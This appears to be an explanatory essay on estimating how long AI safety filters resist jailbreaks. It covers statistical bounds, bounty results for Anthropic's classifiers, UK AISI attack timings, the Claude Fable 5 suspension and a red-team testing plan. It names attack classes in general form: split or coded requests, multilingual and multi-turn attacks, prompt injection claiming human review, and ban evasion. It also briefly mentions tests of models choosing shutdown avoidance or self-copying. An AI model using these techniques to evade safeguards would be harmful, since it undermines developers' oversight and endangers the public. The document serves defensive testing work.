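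The assumption about fixes is probably the hardest to meet for AI models. A developer may train a model to refuse one wording of a jailbreak but leave the underlying weakness in place. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if each fault must cause d failures before engineers remove it, the bound is d times as high. If each weakness takes five patches to remove, the bound in the example rises from one break every 408 hours to one every 82.

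Testing also becomes less productive as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault they found. The total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years. No realistic test would find a particular one of those faults, but a system with enough of them could still fail often.

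### One attacker against an army

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, used this last point to show why attackers have an advantage. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An army's tester can draw on 10 million hours of testing a year, while the tester's opponent has a day job and can manage only 1,000.

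If there are a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, testing turns up one bug about every 1,000 hours. The attacker, who tests for about 1,000 hours a year, finds about one bug in that time. The army finds about 10,000 that year, which is 1% of the total, so the chance that it has found the attacker's bug is about 1%.

Anderson's printed figures are 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, which would require 100 million hours of testing a year. The correct figures strengthen his argument. He also writes that the army will find the attacker's bug after ten years. At the stated rate of testing, the chance by then is only about 10%, and even at 100 million hours a year it would be 63%. The army would need about 69 years at the stated rate to have an even chance of finding that bug.

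The attacker can use any bug, while the army has to find the one the attacker has found. Anderson suggests that defenders could overcome this disadvantage if one repair removes many bugs, or if engineers can make the critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Systems such as CaMeL, which plan an assistant's actions before it reads untrusted material, resemble the second approach. It isn't clear how closely Anderson's example fits AI safeguards, because nobody knows whether a typical safeguard has a million separate weaknesses or a few with many symptoms.

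Keeping a design secret helps less than one might expect, because it hinders testers as well as attackers. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, considered what happens if every bug becomes equally harder for both to find. Attackers make slower progress, but testers leave more bugs for them to find. Under ideal conditions, the two effects cancel out. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, N/(e·t), also doesn't depend on how hard the bugs are to find, since it doesn't contain λ.

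The defender gains if only the testers can see the model's internals. If that access lets a red team find flaws ten times as fast as outsiders can, each hour of its work counts for about ten hours of outside attack. This advantage disappears once the developer publishes the weights.

### Learning from near misses

A tester who only counts successes can't tell 1,000 hopeless attacks from 1,000 that nearly worked. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use this difference. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Two requests with probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion will usually both fail on a single try, but the first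 should worry the developer much more.

Jones and colleagues estimated this probability for each request in a small sample and used the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. Their method assumes that if the highest probability is written as 10^(−k), k shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. They expected this pattern from the statistics of extreme events and often found it in their data.

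Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in a million tries, so k = 6, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000, so k = 4. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies k by two-thirds. For 10,000 requests k should be about 2.7, or a chance of one in 460, and for 100,000 it should be about 1.8, or one in 60. Trying each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

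Jones and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the team forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

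Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that rescaled the whole sample and fitted a bell curve to it.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence. This takes little computation but doesn't count any other wording that gives the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled many answers to each request and looked for a telltale word. They forecast whether the most effective request would work more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were correct.

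They also tested the method on behaviour that no attacker had asked for. They gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The method's advantage was smaller on questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, with an error of 14 points compared with 18. A developer would most need a forecast for those questions.

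These results help estimate what happens when many more people send the same sorts of requests, but they are much less informative about determined attackers. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model, and their larger sets came from the same source as their samples. The largest set was 900 times the size of the smallest sample, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. The researchers believe the pattern would continue at that scale, but checking it directly would be too expensive.

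### Hours are not equal

Every formula above gives each hour of attack equal weight, even if the attacker spends it repeating a few phrasings, as Yin and colleagues' first algorithm did. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, then show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it.

The rule of three gives a much weaker bound when testers duplicate each other's work. If the 25 people in the opening example all worked through the same list of known jailbreaks, their 1,000 hours might be equivalent to only one person's 40. The upper bound would then be 3/40 breaks per hour, or one every 13 hours instead of one every 333.

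A tester can correct for some differences between the test and real attacks. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a method for when the mix of inputs in a test doesn't match the mix in real use. Suppose that half of real attacks will be in languages other than English, but only 100 of the 1,000 test attacks were. For those languages, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%, ten times the bound for the whole test. But a tester can correct only for known differences, and can't include a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

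### Ideas arrive suddenly and spread

The assumption of a constant break rate is least realistic when somebody has a new idea. When NIST advanced SIKE in July 2022, its underlying scheme had been public for eleven years. The formula t/(t + s) would have given it an even chance of lasting another eleven, but it lasted less than a month. One early failure doesn't refute an even chance. The formula is weak here because it assumes the break rate was the same before and after the attack was discovered, even though anyone could run Castryck and Decru's program afterwards.

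A universal jailbreak can spread in the same way. Instead of the 30 breaks that the rule of three allows, there might be one discovery that is copied 100,000 times. The number of separate discoveries then matters less than when the first one happens and how quickly the developer can respond.

The discovery may also come from work on a different target. Nasr and colleagues used the same basic search against several kinds of defence, so a success against one gave them a reason to try it on the next. A safeguard may therefore become easy to break without anyone spending another hour testing it, and nobody could foresee this from the number of hours it had already been tested without a successful attack.

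### Changing the model resets the clock

Hours of testing without a successful attack are evidence about the version that people attacked. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault of any size. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software again for a long time. If a developer adjusts a filter after 900 hours without a successful attack, then tests it for another 100 with the same result, the strict upper bound on the current version's rate of successful attacks is 0.03 per hour, ten times what it would be if the filter had not changed.

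This is too strict for a trivial change, since the earlier hours must still be some evidence about the new version, though it is hard to say how much. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs were, and small changes to a model's training can also have effects that its developer didn't intend. Google found with Gemini 2.5 that rerunning old attacks on a new version is a poor substitute for new hours of testing.

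A developer could instead treat each version as one trial. If n earlier versions have all held up, and the developer started with no opinion about how often they would, the chance that the next one also holds up is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successes, the next version still has a one-in-six chance of failing. The formula also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones in every way that matters.

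Frequent releases make it hard to build up a long testing record on any one version. A full-time attacker works about 520 hours in three months, so a developer that replaces its model that often would need about six attackers to test each version for even 3,000 hours.

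## How long do the safeguards of current AI models hold out?

Published answers range from ten minutes to more than 3,000 hours. Much of this range comes from differences in what testers counted as success, so each figure needs to be read with the tester's definition.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. One checks the user's messages and the other checks the model's output, and either can block the exchange. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then helps generate many example requests and answers from the list, including translations and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks.

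Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that outsiders spent two months attacking a prototype. They were given ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic counted 183 participants as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak.

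The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version. In a static test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86% worked on Claude without the filters and 4.4% worked with them.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a protected Claude model online. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another's was borderline, because the participant had to adapt the method to some questions and supply parts of the last answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal.

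The number of successes depends on the threat. There was one if the worry is a universal method that other people can copy. But an attacker who wants the eight answers for himself can use a different trick for each question, and four people got all eight despite the filters.

The number of hours also depends on who is counted. Anthropic's figure of about 3,700 hours covers the 339 people who got past at least one question. The total for all 13,960 people who tried the demonstration is more than 10,000 hours.

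The demonstration also shows that the prototype's clean record was weak evidence of its strength. If the prototype had been only as strong as the demonstration system, with one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours of skilled attack, it would still have had about a 44% chance of getting through 3,000 hours without one.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when normally it could investigate users who kept triggering them and patch any weakness it found. Both points are reasonable, especially the first, because someone who can't tell a correct recipe from a wrong one has trouble improving a jailbreak.

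### The successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described an improved version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They began by attacking the old filters and found that each depended on a false assumption. The input filter relied on a harmful request being recognisable in the user's text, but attackers could scatter the request in harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. The output filter relied on a harmful answer looking harmful by itself, but attackers could get the model to write in a kind of code that made sense only to someone who had also seen the question.

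Disguises like these make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring. One disguise reduced accuracy much less than the other, so attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less.

The team replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This took a lot of compute, so later versions run a lighter check on every conversation and send only suspicious ones to the full filter. In the final version, the lighter check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

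Outsiders attacked each version under a similar bounty programme, again with eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least half as many checklist points as an unprotected model's answer. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

| Version | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Time to find |
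|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours for the one |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four, and it had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are very small. If the final version were exactly as weak as the previous generation, we would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none and a 32% chance of seeing no attack that answered all eight questions. There is no real evidence that the final version improves on the single filter in the second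 row, because two equally strong systems would produce a result this good nearly half the time.

The design gives a better reason to think the final version is stronger than the old filters, since it removes two known weaknesses. The final version also needs only about a fortieth of the extra computing power that the single filter did, which matters because a company is unlikely to keep running a safeguard it can't afford.

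The zero in the last row also needs care because it comes from the bounty. The bounty recorded no attack that answered all eight questions for the two-stage version either, yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The 1,736 hours spent on the final version are therefore evidence of how well it resists the sort of people who enter bounties.

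The final version did give some dangerous answers. The attack that took 30 hours succeeded on six or seven of the eight questions, which would be enough for someone who needed only one of those answers.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attack AI models in cooperation with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, says that these experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

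The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed only 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, but more than 7 hours on the later one. The time increased roughly fortyfold, but the work was different, because the expert found and used a public attack on the earlier model and had to invent a new one for the later model. The later model's makers had evidently blocked the public attacks, which is progress against amateurs. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

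For this comparison, AISI measured how often the model complied with forbidden requests. It cautions that compliance may not indicate the actual risk, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at AISI, called the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a headline figure for biological weapons is almost no help in predicting whether the same model will assist with fraud. Times also varied among the latest models from different companies, from about 30 minutes for some to about 5 hours for others.

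According to AISI, the differences mostly reflect how much work a company has put into its defences and which topics it has chosen to defend. Some of the filters cover only one subject. Models with published weights are particularly hard to protect, because anyone running one can switch off the filters and easily remove the model's trained refusals.

AISI found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It used attacks from a public contest that it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. But the effect was tiny compared with the change from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and he attributes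 that change to targeted investment by companies.

A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its filter doesn't improve too. For example, the attacker may be able to exchange messages with the model in a language or code that the filter can't interpret.

### The six-hour attack on GPT-5.5

AISI's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. Around the beginning of May, AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the team needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every such request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including ones in which the model acted as an agent over several turns.

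OpenAI then updated its safeguards. AISI tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it, so AISI could not tell whether the changes worked. The six-hour figure applies to the system before the update.

The next model, GPT-5.6, apparently did no better. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's own safety document reports that AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch and developed some of them within hours. OpenAI reportedly reproduced these attacks and blocked them before releasing the model. That protects users against those particular attacks, but if testers found a new one in each round, there were probably more to find. In February 2026, AISI had also announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

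### Which figures can be compared?

AISI's experts broke a model in seven hours, while 183 people failed to break Anthropic's prototype in a total of 3,000 hours. The systems were different, AISI's attackers were probably more skilled, and AISI reports the time spent by an attacker who succeeded, whereas Anthropic's total includes the time of everyone who failed.

Suppose 100 people attack a filter for 30 hours each, and one of them breaks it in the last hour. The filter took 3,000 hours to break if we count everyone's time, or 30 if we count only the successful attacker's. The larger number is more useful for estimating how often breaks will happen among many attackers of similar skill. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service would probably want to know the smaller one, which is how long a single capable person has to work.

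AISI's seven hours are therefore more comparable to the 27, 30, 33 and 100 hours that Cunningham and colleagues report for successful attackers. The comparison still isn't exact, because AISI's attackers were full-time specialists who brought techniques from earlier tests, and they used their own criteria for success.

Comparisons are safest within one team's work, when the topic and the definition of success stay the same. AISI's comparison of a model that took 10 minutes to break with a later one that took 7 hours is a good example, although testers looked up one attack and invented the other. The rates for the four versions of Anthropic's filters are also fairly comparable, though the team changed the protected model during the series and changed the questions and prizes for the two-stage version.

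Anthropic arranged 3,000 hours of testing on its prototype and 1,736 on the successor. Neither system had failed by its own definition when the testing stopped, so we don't know how much longer either would have lasted. The difference in hours therefore doesn't show that the prototype was stronger.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak by ordering restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw a model from all its users. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work but released Fable 5 to everyone, so Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards.

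Those safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using classifiers to block them as they arrive, and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Fable 5 might therefore not help a programmer with an innocent debugging question, but an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should still reach only material of little value.

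Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines here as a method that unblocks a wide range of hacking capabilities. When it released the model, the company also said that people would probably find some jailbreaks.

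On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Anthropic, the government's letter didn't explain the national-security concern in any detail.

The order came after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got past the safeguards and induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned the vulnerabilities but not this code.

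Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure comes from testing a patch against the attack it was designed to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the patch would work against an attacker who adapts. The time skilled people need to get around the new classifier would be more relevant evidence.

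### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic described the task as routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked only out of caution.

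It also objected to the precedent, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled a model for each one would stop almost all new releases. AISI's record supports this objection. Its experts had developed a far broader attack on GPT-5.5 only weeks earlier, and GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June.

There is still a reasonable case for what the government did. Officials knew that the model behind Fable 5 was exceptionally good at hacking, and that researchers had got past its safeguards soon after release. A report of a few successful requests doesn't show how much further the same technique could go. Anthropic, Amazon and the government took about two weeks to find out, and attackers could have used that time if the technique had gone much further. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also incomplete, because a jailbreak does more damage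 when the underlying model is more capable.

Other models could reproduce Amazon's results, so those particular results weren't dangerous, but the technique might still have produced worse ones. Anthropic's most important claim is that the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos 5, though it had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

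Even if Anthropic was right about the severity, the government had little evidence on which to base its decision. The company's complaint that the order lacked a transparent process is stronger than its complaint that officials overreacted. With an agreed process, Amazon's researchers, Anthropic and the government could have debated the same evidence before anyone shut the model down.

Anthropic also disputed a well-known independent jailbreaker's claim that he had got around Fable 5's restrictions by using several AI agents together. According to OffSeq's summary of the dispute, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, and that the method hadn't defeated the classifiers.

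Part of this disagreement is about what to call a jailbreak. A model may answer a question that its training should have made it refuse, while the classifiers don't block the answer because it isn't dangerous. It's then fair for the jailbreaker to say he got around a restriction and for Anthropic to say its main defence held. By the same reasoning, the Amazon result was a real jailbreak even if the answers were harmless, because the classifiers were supposed to block those requests.

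### A scale for severity

Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In a more detailed draft, Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Ratings depend on four factors and run from CJS-0, for findings of no real consequence, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

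| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

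The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

The scale captures differences between jailbreaks that the time needed to find them does not. If two attacks each take an expert seven hours to develop, but one then works immediately for anyone who copies it while the other needs an expert every time, the first is much more dangerous. The rating can also change while the model stays the same. A jailbreak that took months to find scores zero for discoverability if a researcher reports it privately, but gets the maximum if somebody posts it online.

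Most disputes will probably be about capability gain. Anthropic illustrates this criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have scored high. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 for the same reason.

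This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since fixing one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But the baseline includes other companies' models. If five companies released models that could all be jailbroken to help with the same serious attack, each company could rate its own jailbreak at zero by pointing to the other four, even though together they had made the attack available to everyone. A government that wants to know the total risk would need to measure against the tools that existed before any of those models.

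A developer that rates its own jailbreaks can't lower the final level, but it can choose which weaker models to compare with and decide whether their answers are equivalent. The scale would be more convincing if someone independent made that comparison.

### The safeguards keep changing

Fable 5's safeguards have changed again since July. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. In August, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to allow more harmless questions, and the number diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. But the thousands of hours of attacks before launch tested a version with a much larger safety margin, so they are weaker evidence about the current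 one.

The hacking safeguards also became less strict. Anthropic says the safeguards of Fable 5.1, released in September, produce 60% fewer false alarms than before, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Any customer can now request much of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June.

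## How should a testing programme be designed to expose hidden assumptions?

Anthropic's older filters each depended on an assumption that attackers showed to be false. If a developer writes such assumptions down before release, testers can attack each one deliberately, and nobody has to wait for an outsider to come across the false ones. A testing programme built on this idea has nine steps:

1. State the claim so that an attack could refute it.
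2. List every assumption the claim needs.
3. Give each assumption its own attack.
4. Test the components separately and together.
5. Widen the attackers' access from outputs to scores to full internals.
6. Raise the attack budget until the success rate levels off.
7. Repair what the attackers broke.
8. Retest with attackers who have not seen the system.
9. Start again after any material change.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a more general sequence, in which developers state their requirements, describe their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and then decide whether all of this is enough. Most of the nine steps concern gathering the evidence.

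Suppose a company's chatbot knows enough biology to help someone make a pathogen. A filter reads each question together with its answer and blocks dangerous exchanges.

### A claim that an attack could refute

Suppose the company claims that its filter "robustly prevents biological misuse". No test could refute this, because the company can always say that a successful attack was too minor to count. AISI advises developers to turn a rule about what users may not do into a requirement that the safeguards stop them from doing it, and to name the attackers they have in mind. The claim also needs numbers. For example:

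*A person with no training in biology, $30,000 and an ordinary account can't get useful answers to more than five of 50 listed questions in 200 hours, even with jailbreaks that other people have published or are selling.*

This claim is false if an attacker can get six answers in 150 hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attacker and presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated threshold.

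They also show how a developer could choose a figure such as 200 hours. Let *r* be the number of answers an attacker has obtained, *Q* the number they can use per day, and *E(r)* the extra time needed to get those answers past the safeguards. If p(t) is the chance of causing the harm after t days of work, then

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

With the safeguards, the attacker eventually learns the same things, but more slowly. Suppose a novice needs 40 answers, can use two a day, and has a 10% chance of success after using them all. Without the filter, this takes 20 days. If the company's claim is true, the filter adds more than 200 hours, or 25 working days, for a total of at least 45. Suppose also that 30% of people who try would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 45, and that anyone who gives up before finishing has no chance of success. The filter then reduces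 the chance of success per attempt from 3% to 0.5% or less.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and nobody has good data on how long would-be poisoners persist. But testers can use the calculation to decide what to measure. It also shows that a filter that only delays an attacker gives little protection against harms that need just two or three answers.

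### Listing and attacking the assumptions

Each assumption should be a sentence that could turn out to be false. The filter needs at least these eight:

| Assumption | Category of test |
|---|---|
| Harm shows within one exchange | Requests spread over several exchanges or accounts |
| The filter can interpret every language the model can | Rare and mixed languages, codes, images |
| Text that the filter reads can't give it instructions | Prompt injection aimed at the filter |
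| The 50 questions represent what an attacker needs | New questions from biologists who haven't seen the list |
| Every route to the model passes through the filter | Other products and developer interfaces |
| Banned users stay out | Attempts to open new accounts |
| The grader recognises a useful answer | Marking by specialists |
| Customers get the system that was tested | Comparison of versions and settings |

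The assumption about instructions is worth writing down, even though it may look too obvious. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers got past early versions of the company's filters with text that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the material. Anthropic has since fixed this.

A filter can withstand attacks on two assumptions separately but fail when an attacker combines them. It may recognise a dangerous request written in an unusual language, and one spread over five messages, but miss one that is both in an unusual language and spread over five messages. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) covers AI agents' responses to illicit requests that extend over several turns and several languages. If a team has listed eight assumptions, there are 28 pairs, so it can try most of the sensible combinations.

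Designers' lists of assumptions will leave out the ones they don't know they are making. The company can ask someone who didn't build the filter to go through the explanation of why it works and write down the assumptions behind each step. It should also give some attackers the claim but not the list, so that the list doesn't limit what they try. After every successful attack, the testers should check whether the assumption it defeated was on the list. If it usually wasn't, the company knows less about its filter than it thought, and should spend more of the budget on attackers who are free to choose their own approach.

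### The parts and the whole

Besides using the filter, the company has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it closes the accounts of users who keep making them. Testing only the whole system can hide a weakness in one part. If the model refuses nearly everything the attackers ask, the filter is rarely tested on a dangerous answer, and nobody learns how well it would work if someone got past the refusals. Testers should therefore also attack the filter on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

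Account closures are easier to test separately, because if the company kept banning its own red team, the attackers would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling attackers when they would have lost an account and adding a penalty to their recorded time, based on how long a separate team takes to get a new account. If an attacker spends 60 hours on the filter and would have lost eight accounts that each take five hours to replace, the recorded time is 100 hours. Experts have to adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the testers can't try, such as buying stolen identities.

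Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how well the safeguards work together. Suppose the refusals and the filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures were independent, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But if the same disguise defeats both, as many as 10% could get through. Nasr and colleagues kept getting past the model and its detectors even when several safeguards operated together, which suggests that failures often overlap. The company can measure the overlap only by attacking the complete system, preferably with attackers who have already beaten each part.

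### More access and a bigger budget

An ordinary customer sees only whether the filter blocked an answer. Suppose it blocks any exchange with a danger score above 0.50. An attacker who can't see the scores may give up after reducing one from 0.99 to 0.51, because both attempts are refused. Seeing the scores would show the attacker that the change nearly worked. A tester with full access to the filter's internals can also calculate which changes would reduce the score fastest.

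The company may object that these tests exaggerate the danger because customers never see scores. That is a fair objection to the time the attack took, so the testers should record times separately for each level of access. But the flaw still matters if the finished attack works for someone who sees only outputs, because a customer could find it too, though probably more slowly.

Testers can decide when to raise the budget by plotting how many requests have got through after each new strategy. *Helpful to a Fault* borrows this idea from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last. If S is the number of the first strategy that works for a given request, then

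Discovery(s) = Pr(S ≤ s) = 1 − Survival(s)

Suppose attackers get 10% of the filter's 50 questions answered with their first strategy, 30% by the fifth, 40% by the tenth and 42% by the twentieth. The discovery curve has levelled off, so another ten strategies of the same sort would probably add little. But the attackers may simply have run out of ideas, so the testers should try a different kind of attacker before they stop. The curve can also distinguish a filter that fails immediately from one that fails only after 15 strategies, even if both end at 42%.

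Testers can also measure the budget in money, but the average cost per jailbreak may mislead. Suppose a team spends $10,000 and finds 100 universal jailbreaks, an average of $100 each. If the jailbreaks have nothing in common, an attacker might well find one for about $100, but if they are all variants of one idea, the attacker has to find that idea first, which may have taken most of the $10,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore separately estimates what an attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak.

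### Repair, retest and restart

If attackers beat the filter by spreading a request over several messages, the company could train the filter on those conversations, which would stop the same attacks and perhaps similar ones. Or it could redesign the filter to read the whole conversation, which would remove the assumption that harm is visible within a single exchange. Anthropic made both kinds of repair. It patched the flaw involving false claims of human review, but it restructured its safeguards to address a whole class of attack after government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations.

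A redesign usually brings new assumptions. The improved filter relies on harm being visible within a single conversation, but an attacker can spread an attack over several. The company should add this assumption to the list and test it like the rest.

The developer can hold back some of the successful attacks to check that a repair fixes more than the examples used to make it. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer trains on the red team's attacks only through the patching process that will operate after release. Otherwise the safeguards may become good at stopping only those particular attackers.

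The original attackers will also tend to repeat what worked before, so the retest needs people who haven't seen the system. The company should still include the original attackers, since Anthropic says that outside teams found more complex flaws as they got to know its safeguards over repeated tests. It should report the two groups' results separately.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes changes that may call for new tests, such as letting customers retrain a model. Some of these happen outside the company, for instance when someone discovers a new way around safeguards, so the filter may need testing again even if nobody has changed it. Testers can use the list of assumptions to decide where to start. They might start with the assumption about languages if a new model knows more of them, or with the assumption that harm shows within a single conversation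 if a chatbot begins to remember earlier ones. Because retraining can have unintended effects, the company should also repeat a smaller version of every other test.

### How many flaws did the testers miss?

Testers can estimate the number of flaws, which Bishop and Bloomfield's bound requires, by planting flaws or by comparing two teams.

In the planting method, someone outside the red team adds ten known weaknesses to a copy of the filter, perhaps by leaving certain subjects out of its training. The attackers don't know what the weaknesses are. Suppose they find six of the ten, along with 12 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, they have found about 60% of the real flaws too, so there are about 12/0.6 = 20 in total and about eight are still undiscovered.

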